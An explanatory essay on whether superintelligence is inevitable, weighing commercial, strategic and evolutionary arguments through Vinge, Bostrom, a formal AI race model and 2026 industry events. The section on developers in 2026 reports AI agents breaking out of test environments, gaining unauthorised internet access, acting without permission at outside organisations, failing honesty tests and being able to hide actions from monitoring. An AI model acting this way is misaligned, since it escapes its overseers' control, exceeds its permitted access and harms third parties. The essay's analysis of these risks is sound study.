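# Is superintelligence inevitable? The economic, strategic and evolutionary arguments, and how to weigh them

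## What it means to say that superintelligence cannot be avoided

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but many of the people trying to, and many who fear they will succeed, accept the inevitability claim, which is that someone will build it whatever choices people make. The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made one of the best-known statements of this claim at a NASA symposium in 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities of greater-than-human intelligence, and that progress would then be so fast that the old ways of thinking about the future would fail. He called this event the Singularity and wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will."

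Vinge thought competition would keep progress going even if every government in the world understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a great economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He used the same reasoning against trying to make superhuman machines safe by building rules into them. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than one without them, so competing people would favour the more dangerous model.

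Vinge was giving a structural explanation, one based on the incentives and constraints that actors face rather than on whether they want the Singularity. On his account, a government that fears superhuman machines would act the same way as one that wants them, because each expects its rivals to pursue whatever it gives up.

The claim that superintelligence cannot be avoided need not rest on technological determinism, the family of views on which technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Ibo van de Poel's *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020) reduces the strong version to two assumptions: technology develops by its own laws, hardly open to human choice, and its impact on society is deterministic. Vinge's argument needs neither, because he attributed the Singularity to human competitiveness together with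 the possibilities inherent in technology, and competitiveness is a fact about people. Van de Poel leaves room for such a position. He writes that technologies are often hard to steer, for reasons that are at least partly social, including organisational complexity, economic considerations and the distribution of power. Someone who accepts a structural explanation like this can still ask what would change the incentives, which a strict determinist would see no point in asking.

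Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, the management scholars El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) complain that writers use the two terms interchangeably. This habit hides a step in the argument, because showing that AGI is inevitable shows that superintelligence is inevitable only if AGI leads to superintelligence. The usual argument that it does comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Those activities include designing machines, so it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Vinge saw little doubt that if people can build a machine equal to a human,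 they could build a superior one soon afterwards.

### The argument in premises

Written out, Vinge's argument and most later versions of it look like this:

1. Superintelligence is feasible.
2. Some actors will always have strong reasons to build it.
3. No restraint will hold, where restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that people could build or use.
4. Therefore, someone will build superintelligence.

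Each premise must be judged on a different kind of evidence, and a person can know a lot about one premise and very little about the others.

Whether superintelligence is feasible is a question for physics, computer science and the study of the brain. Vinge took the doubts seriously. He mentioned the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had both argued against machine minds. He also described a workshop of August 1992 whose participants mostly believed in thinking machines but disagreed about how close computers were to matching the brain's power. A minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand. Most expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than is generally believed, in which case the machines might have been short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if superintelligence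 proved infeasible, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have superb signal processing in which nothing ever "woke up".

That stall did not happen. In the essay *On Inevitability* (2026), Fernando Borretti, who rejects the inevitability claim, grants that in five years AI went from systems that could barely form a sentence to autonomous cybercrime. He also finds it reasonable to think that engineers can outdo the brain, because the brain is the product of evolution, which cannot plan or easily backtrack. Such progress makes the premise much more plausible than it was in 1993, though it is weaker evidence about how far AI will eventually go.

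"Feasible" can also mean either that the laws of physics permit superintelligence or that the actors who want it could build it with the money and skill they have. The argument works only if superintelligence is feasible in the second sense, because physics may permit things that nobody could ever build.

The premise about motives needs evidence from economics and politics: what companies and states spend on AI, what they expect to gain, and what they do when the dangers become plain to them. Investment figures show that some actors want superintelligence now. To argue that some always will, Vinge had to rely on a general view of human nature. Borretti replies that the motive rests on a mistake. He expects superintelligence to end in loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built, and then the riches would not go to the people who built it.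 If he is right, the motive could weaken as more people came to see this. But an actor who thinks the danger is small would still have the motive, and the premise requires only one such actor with enough money.

The evidence bearing on the premise about restraint is the historical record of technologies that people held back, together with facts about how many actors could build superintelligence and how easily others could watch them. Vinge gave no cases to support the premise. Borretti counts two frontier companies, both in one city, which must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move the frontier slightly, and he asks how something so centralised can be inevitable. His count is strict, but even ten companies would be few enough for a regulator to identify them all. The count doesn't settle whether the number will stay small as the technology gets cheaper.

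Evidence about restraint is also difficult to interpret because people's beliefs affect it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. Legislators who are sure that no ban can last will not attempt one, and the absence of bans will then look like proof that they were right.

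Advocates point to three causes to explain why the motives to build more capable AI are so strong and the restraints so weak. In commercial competition, companies build it because a rival that got there first could take their market. In strategic competition, states build it because they fear what another state could do to them with a lead. In evolutionary selection, variants that persist or copy themselves more successfully become more common, so careful companies and less capable machines dwindle even if nobody intends it. Vinge named the commercial and military advantages. Borretti lists selection among the things that make the claim of inevitability easy to believe, since in the long run one expects the smart, fast and cheap to outcompete the dumb, slow and expensive.

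### The bare form, and who believes it

Some people argue straight from the feasibility of superintelligence to its inevitability. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, for example, cite "Gabor's law", named after the physicist Dennis Gabor, which holds that everything technologically possible ends up being realised. They take it from Urban and Glenny's *Can we survive our future?* (1972), a volume of interviews that Radio Free Europe had broadcast in 1970 and 1971. The law seems hard to reconcile with Gabor's more famous line from 1963, "the future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented", which the essay *You can't predict the future by inventing it* quotes in order to dispute it. That line suggests that people can invent more than one future, while the law allows only one.

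The idea is older than the label: in October 1965 the Canadian philosopher George Grant complained that people no longer asked whether the space programme served any human good, and assumed that if something can be done, "it must be done and it surely will be done". *If it can be done, it must be done*, from McLuhan's New Sciences, quotes him alongside similar words from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. Both men were attacking the idea. Grant's phrase combines three claims that *Technological or Media Determinism*, by the media scholar Daniel Chandler (1995), separates. The "technological imperative" can mean that people ought to do whatever they are able to do, that they must do it to keep some system running, or that in time they will. Only the last is a prediction, and the other two don't support it. It is also false as a prediction about every possible technology, since Chandler points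 out that people leave some feasible technologies undeveloped and reject others after developing them. Any support for the inevitability claim must therefore come from the premises about motive and restraint, which Gabor's law leaves out.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane show how hard it is to hold the unqualified claim of inevitability consistently. They warn early on that expert surveys cannot establish that AGI is inevitable, because it also depends on politics and regulation. But they conclude that the race for AGI follows Gabor's law and that no warning will change its course.

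People who believe that superintelligence is inevitable disagree about whether it will be good. Van de Poel finds the same disagreement among people who believe that technology in general is beyond human choice. They include philosophers who loathed modern technology, such as Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger, and people who expect it to bring prosperity and freedom. The start-up Mechanize has published an essay that treats the automation of all work as both unavoidable and welcome, while Vinge called himself a technological optimist and still listed human extinction among the possible results. Borretti finds the belief in inevitability in three groups that want different things: executives who conclude that they must build superintelligence first and build it well, national-security officials who conclude that they must beat China to it, and safety researchers who conclude that the only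 useful work left is to make it go right. Believers with such different hopes still repeat, for the most part, the same few premises, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Four readings of "inevitable"

They also use one word for several claims. To distinguish these claims, let *c* be a course that humanity might take, covering everything that companies, states and individuals do, and let *T*(*c*) be the year in which someone first builds superintelligence on that course. If nobody ever does, *T*(*c*) is infinite.

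On the eventual reading, superintelligence arrives at some point, so *T*(*c*) is finite for every *c*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful defence of a similar claim, the Technological Completion Conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to the conjecture, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". This is more modest than Gabor's law because it covers only important basic capabilities, not every gadget. Bostrom argues that funding decisions can speed up or delay a capability, but as long as research continues in general, instruments and understanding improve. Eventually, either somebody reaches the capability by an indirect route or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

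Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that endless effort would not reach it. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even as other research continues, because they lost the motive or chose restraint. The conjecture also assumes that humanity does not give up science and technology, and Bostrom allows that it might. So even if the conjecture is true, it makes superintelligence inevitable only if research continues, though few people would want to stop it.

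To apply the conjecture to superintelligence, one has to say which capability is meant. It might be the ability to build a superintelligent machine. But Bostrom adds that having a capability does not mean using it in a particular way, or at all, so the conjecture could hold in a world where people knew how to build such a machine but never did. Or the capabilities might be those a superintelligence would be useful for, such as curing diseases. Then the conjecture could hold in a world where human scientists and lesser machines found the cures more slowly. On either reading, the conclusion that superintelligence is inevitable requires a further premise about what people will choose to do.

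On the dated reading, *T*(*c*) falls within *n* years from now for every *c*. Borretti calls this "*n*-inevitable". Someone might hold, for example, that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable, though Borretti denies both. The dated reading is a much stronger and riskier claim than the eventual reading. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, but that gave believers in the eventual reading no reason to doubt it. Vinge also attached dates to his prediction.

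On the route reading, people cannot avoid a particular way of reaching superintelligence, such as a few companies competing to train ever larger models. Vinge did not hold this view. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought that having several routes was a reason for confidence that one would succeed. It is, but it is also a reason to doubt that any particular one is necessary. If people reached superhuman intelligence by improving human brains, his prediction would come true without anyone building superintelligent AI. Although Vinge thought the event itself was fixed, he thought people could partly shape how it came about. He said that "we are the initiators", free to set initial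 conditions that make the outcome less harmful, even if the right nudge may be hard to find.

On the last reading, superintelligence arrives by default, unless people act together to prevent it. That is, *T*(*c*) is finite for every course on which companies and states act separately, but infinite, or at least very large, for at least one joint course. Strictly speaking, someone who believes this does not believe the inevitability claim, since joint action could prevent superintelligence or long delay it. This reading needs only a weaker premise about restraint, that no restraint by one company or one country will hold. Much talk of inevitability is defensible only on this reading. Vinge clearly meant more, since he thought that progress would continue even if all the world's governments feared it. Borretti thinks that China and the West could cooperate because neither gains by destroying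 itself. They disagree about whether joint action can work, and arguments about what isolated actors would do cannot settle that.

It is a mistake to prove one reading of "inevitable" and then rely on another. Borretti gives the example of arguing that humans will probably not be the dominant intelligence in the universe a million years from now, so we should build superintelligent AI today. He compares this to reasoning that because I will die some day, I may as well die today.

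Superintelligence could be almost certain to arrive eventually and still be unlikely to arrive by a given date. If a worldwide ban on it had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any given year, the chance of the ban failing within *n* years would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is under 10 per cent over ten years, but more than 99.99 per cent over a thousand, which most people would call inevitable. Suppose also that someone would build superintelligence soon after the ban collapsed. An executive who uses the thousand-year figure to argue that the company may as well go ahead now, because the outcome is settled, is treating evidence that superintelligence will be built eventually as evidence that it will be built soon.

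Even the thousand-year figure depends on the assumption that the yearly risk of the ban failing never falls. If that risk began at 1 per cent and halved every year, as institutions settled and people got used to them, the chance of the ban ever failing would stay below 2 per cent. The board would need to know whether someone else would build superintelligence within the next few years if this company did not, which depends on who its rivals are, how much they can spend, and how far behind they are.

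## Commercial competition between AI developers

An AI developer has only a handful of rivals. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, train large models of their own. The commercial argument that superintelligence is inevitable holds that each of these companies is under too much commercial pressure to stop while the others carry on, whatever its managers think of the danger. A company sees a huge prize, commits money in advance to win it, and takes on investors who expect it to grow. If it then slows down, it risks losing staff to whoever leads and customers to whoever releases first. The evidence for some of these steps is much better than for others.

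### From the prize to the penalty for being late

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that companies want AGI because it could replace workers outright instead of making them more productive. The money at stake is what employers now pay people for their work, which Aguirre compares with a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. He points to OpenAI's definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. He also argues that a company will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace an employee, while nobody will pay that much for a productivity tool. Aguirre wants governments to stop the race to AGI, and he is partly inferring the companies' motive, since he admits that most of them avoid discussing it in public.

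Even a small share of the world's paid work would be worth several times what a leading AI developer earns today. The World Bank put world output last year at $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If half of that paid for labour and AI took over 1 per cent of the work at the same price, developers would earn about $590 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or about $68 billion at a yearly rate.

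The price would probably fall, though. If three developers sell equally good replacements for an accountant, they will undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running the model, and most of the gain will go to the accountant's former employer. A developer keeps a large share only while its model is better than the others, which gives developers a reason to race for the lead.

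Replacing workers also requires only AGI. An employer who wants an accountant's work done does not obviously need a system far more capable than any accountant. The commercial reason to go further is that AI researchers are workers too, and a company that automated their work could improve its models faster than its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds this reasoning in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. By his reading, the core of the business plan is AI that helps build better AI, as in I. J. Good's argument, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

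To compete, developers sign contracts for computing capacity, or "compute", years before they know what it will earn them. Financial Express puts Anthropic's commitments at the end of September at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Mint gives $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030, and Mowshowitz gives roughly $800 billion. The New Republic, in *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $475 billion over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. The totals seem to differ because they cover different contracts or come from different versions of the filing.

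Such a commitment makes a long pause hard to afford. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. A company paying at this rate would spend about $1.1 billion during an eleven-day pause, whether or not its chips trained anything. It could recover some of the money by using the idle chips to serve customers, but it could not stop and wait for a year without finding another way to pay.

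Other companies are raising and spending on the same scale. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion by the autumn, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, though not all of it was for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year, but OpenAI has not confirmed the figure.

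Investors add pressure because they have already paid for future growth. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion and ended the first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. That valuation was about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

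But Anthropic's shareholders have less power over it than this suggests. Mint reports that the seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. The company also doesn't need cash immediately. Its net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 came largely from accounting for bonds that convert into shares, and Cyprus Mail puts its operating loss for the same period at only $693 million. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, and the listing brought in roughly $79 billion more. The total of about $210 billion would pay for a long delay in releasing a model, but it covers less than a quarter of the $895.4 billion in commitments. The founders could slow down for some months, but to do so for several years they would need either more revenue or more investors.

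The step in the argument about staff has the least evidence. If researchers want to work on the best models and hold shares in the winner, a company that falls behind will lose the people it needs to catch up. This is plausible, but Anthropic's history is evidence against it. Gulf News describes its founders as defectors from OpenAI who were worried about safety, so they left a leading company to start one that then trailed it. Their departure also created another competitor, which may matter more for the race than where any individual researcher works.

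The penalty for a late or disappointing release is easier to see. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47 per cent from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to others. He says people disliked several versions of its Opus model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, though he mentions claims that the season also played a part. Customers did look elsewhere, but Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly.

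Being second also has advantages. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include other developers training their models on Claude's answers. If followers can learn from the leader's product for the price of a subscription, being first is less of an advantage.

### A model of the race

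More than a decade before these contracts, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute built a small mathematical model of such a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has these parts:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
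- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The number *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

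A team gains more by cutting corners when *μ* is small, because doing so can easily decide the race. When *μ* is large, the teams differ so much in ability that a little less safety rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices such that no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. Since they are in the same position, suppose that both choose the same *s*, which gives each an even chance of winning.

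Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its score rises by *ε*, and its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. When it wins instead of the other team, its expected payoff goes from *s*(1 − *e*) to *s*, a gain of *se*. So the benefit of the cut is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is that in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe by *ε*, which costs *ε*/2. In equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal:

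*se*/*μ* = 1/2, and so *s* = *μ*/(2*e*).

If *μ*/(2*e*) is more than 1, both teams choose total safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(2*e*). With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 per cent.

Both teams would do better under total safety. At *s* = 0.5, each has a one-in-two chance of winning and, if it wins, a one-in-two chance that its AI works. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both chose total safety. But if both chose total safety, either could gain by cutting its own. A team that cut its safety to 0.8 while the other stayed at 1 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent and its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.54, while the other's payoff would fall to 0.32. The other team would then have a reason to cut as well, and both would keep cutting until they reached 0.5.

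With *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so more teams or more enmity means less safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | *μ* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
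|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Surprisingly, knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. The second team could overtake only by choosing safety more than Δ below the leader's, which isn't worth the risk as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. So the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or total safety if its lead is bigger than *e*. A leader with a close rival therefore takes large risks, whereas teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell whether they are ahead or by how much.

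Adding teams nearly always raises the chance of disaster. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak team wins by taking risks. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

Today's developers are closest to the public case, because they publish test results and anyone can try their products. Armstrong and colleagues warn that keeping capabilities secret, which might seem safer, can undermine the trust that teams need to reach agreements. They suggest lowering enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries, and reducing the number of teams by encouraging mergers. Commercial ties are lowering enmity to some extent, because a company that earns money from a rival's success has less to lose if the rival wins.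 SpaceX, for example, sells compute to Anthropic while competing with it, and The New Republic reports that SpaceX is also widely believed to be one of Anthropic's two largest customers.

### What the model assumes

In this model, somebody always builds the AI. Teams choose how careful to be, but none of them can drop out, and they cannot all decide to wait. Because the model assumes that superintelligence will be built, it gives no support to the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. It does support a claim about how people will build superintelligence if they are racing.

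The model also assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything. In 2026, several companies sell competing AI systems and replace them every few months, so a company that loses one round can still compete in the next. A short delay therefore does less harm than it would in the model. The assumption of a single race fits better if one company's AI might start improving itself so fast that nobody could catch up.

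The danger of a commercial race depends heavily on *e*. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, it would be strange for a company to see losing market share that way. Managers who really believed in the danger should have an *e* close to 0. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and public capabilities, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 10 per cent. A very dangerous commercial race therefore requires either unusual hatred between rivals or managers who don't believe the disaster will happen. Disbelief seems much more likely, and it is also easier to change because evidence can persuade people of a danger.

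In the model, safety only slows a team down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that developers have an incentive to make AI safe in at least some respects, because otherwise it won't work well in the real world. For example, an AI that deletes a customer's files is a bad product. The commenter also proposes adding a government regulator to the model. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple, and list refinements such as levels of enmity that vary between teams and uncertain information about capabilities.

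### What developers did in 2026

If the commercial argument is right, we should expect companies to drop safety measures that would weaken their competitive position and keep those that have little effect on it. Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 fits this prediction well. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

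This is close to how the leader behaves in the model when capabilities are public, which is to be careful in proportion to its lead. Anthropic was founded by people who worried about safety, but its rules still took competitors into account in July, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) included an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Its June report, *When AI builds itself*, said that Anthropic would pause only if its rivals at the frontier verifiably did so too, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* by Tech Trenches, a critic of the company.

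The best evidence on the other side is that companies have paused training several times. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in training its most advanced models. Miranda (2026) links the pause to security risks in OpenAI's next model, Astra, in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*. The pause covered only reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) for models that OpenAI meant to release, according to Standart in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

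OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and restarted training on 1 October. According to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), it also cancelled the October release of its next model after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty.

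There is little evidence that the training pauses set OpenAI back much. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, after the first pause, and Standart reports that the model beat Anthropic's and Google's on a range of tests, though not on all. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic did badly relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, which contained OpenAI's first pause and nearly all of its second. If press reports are right, OpenAI's revenue also grew, from over $40 billion a year in mid-August (The Business Times) to nearly $70 billion six weeks later (Axios). OpenAI must have lost some research time, but it still gained on its closest rival.

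Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Companies prepare such releases over months, so the timing isn't evidence that Anthropic took advantage of the pause. Eleven days is probably too short a pause for a rival to gain much from.

The pauses also had ordinary business reasons. A company whose models attack other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Fixing the environments before training more capable models in them was prudent even for a company that cared only about profit. OpenAI also decided for itself when the work was done. In October, the evaluators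 METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned release in a market where customers move to the best model. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and a model that is dishonest with its users may not have sold well. Calling off a release is also a much smaller step than ending the research behind it.

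None of this refutes the commercial argument, which is consistent with companies taking some precautions. In the model, two evenly matched and hostile teams still choose *s* = 0.5. The pauses do refute the cruder idea that competition makes any halt impossible. But OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, and a serious test would be a company that stopped for a year while its rivals overtook it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a much longer delay in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. He wrote that "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk if people used it for alignment research (quoted in Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). But he addressed this proposal to the whole industry. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded outside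 evaluators on its own but considers the rest of the plan useless unless the other companies join in.

Amodei made a stronger promise on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety and human control, and would not yield to business or political pressure. The Hindustan Times report, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, mentions no exception for when a competitor is close behind. If Anthropic keeps this promise when doing so is expensive, the commercial argument will be much weaker. But the company withdrew a similar pledge in February, so the promise alone is weak evidence.

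"Pacing the Frontier" shows that some employees, as well as chief executives, support slowing down. That is consistent with a structural explanation, in which competition keeps companies racing even if their employees dislike it. The letter would count for more if the people behind it refused to work on the next model. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so if enough of them refused at several companies at once, racing would become more expensive for all of them.

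Amodei's essay is harder to reconcile with the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. An executive who wants everyone to slow down but won't do it alone fits the structural explanation, but he is also saying that he would stop if the others did. His position supports the weaker claim that superintelligence arrives by default and counts against the claim that it is inevitable.

### Investment and law can change

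The commercial motive depends partly on continued funding from investors, which may not last. By the autumn of 2026, investors had become more doubtful. Before the listing, Cyprus Mail reported that some current and prospective investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, and that analysts expected valuations across the sector to fall. According to The New Republic, AI companies had accounted for nearly three quarters of the year's gains in the S&P 500 share index, so a disappointment at one of them could spread. Anthropic's record sale shows that investors were still providing money in November. But a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments depends more on investors' money than a cautious one would.

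A crash would slow the race without ending it. Developers would buy fewer chips and train smaller models, and some would fail. The potential profits would remain, though, and investors might return once compute had become cheaper. This is compatible with the view that superintelligence is inevitable eventually, but anyone who expects it within a few years is assuming that investors will keep funding development throughout.

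Law can act on the motive more directly. Aguirre proposes that governments measure the compute that developers use, cap it by law, and require strong safety guarantees before anyone trains the most dangerous systems. He thinks governments could enforce this because only a few companies make the specialised chips. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so developers would have to pay even if they had not been careless.

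In the race model, liability for disasters leads teams to choose more safety. Suppose two teams know nothing about capabilities, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1. A successful project is worth 1, and a winner whose AI causes a disaster must pay a penalty *F*. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* then lowers a team's expected payoff by *ε*(1 + *F*)/2 instead of *ε*/2. The cut still improves the team's chance of winning, but winning is worth less because the winner might have to pay the penalty, so this benefit falls from *εs* to *ε*(*s* − (1 − *s*)*F*). Setting the loss equal to the benefit gives a safety level of *s* = (1 + 3*F*)/(2 + 2*F*). A penalty worth half the prize would reduce the chance of disaster from 50 to about 17 per cent, and a penalty as large as the prize would make both teams choose total safety.

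No court could collect such a penalty if the disaster killed everyone or bankrupted the company. Liability would have to affect developers earlier, for example through penalties for smaller accidents or through insurance that a developer must buy before training. A cap on compute avoids this problem because it applies before any harm occurs. It would also protect a careful company from careless competitors, as long as it applied to all of them.

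That condition is the difficult one. A cap in one country would bind only the developers there, so a government that fears foreign developers will take the lead has a reason not to impose a cap.

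## Strategic competition between states

When a government refuses to limit its own AI developers because it fears foreign competitors, it gives foreign governments the same reason to refuse. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose the United States trains a model to find software flaws so that it can fix them in its own power grid. The same model could find flaws in China's grid, and Chinese officials can't tell which use the Americans intend. If China builds a similar model to protect itself, the Americans have a reason to build a better one.

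AI is also hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead, and each may fear that it is behind.

The fear is greatest if AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe how a state with AGI could automate most work, including research, so that its economy and technology would pull away from everyone else's and military superiority would follow. Nuclear weapons might not protect the other states, because deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack. Some analysts worry that very capable AI could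 find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, even against a superintelligence. But as Rendall and colleagues note, a state that wrongly fears for its deterrent may still be quick to fire in a crisis.

The strategic argument is that a major power that held back while its rival built superintelligence would be at the rival's mercy, so each must build it, even if each would prefer that nobody did.

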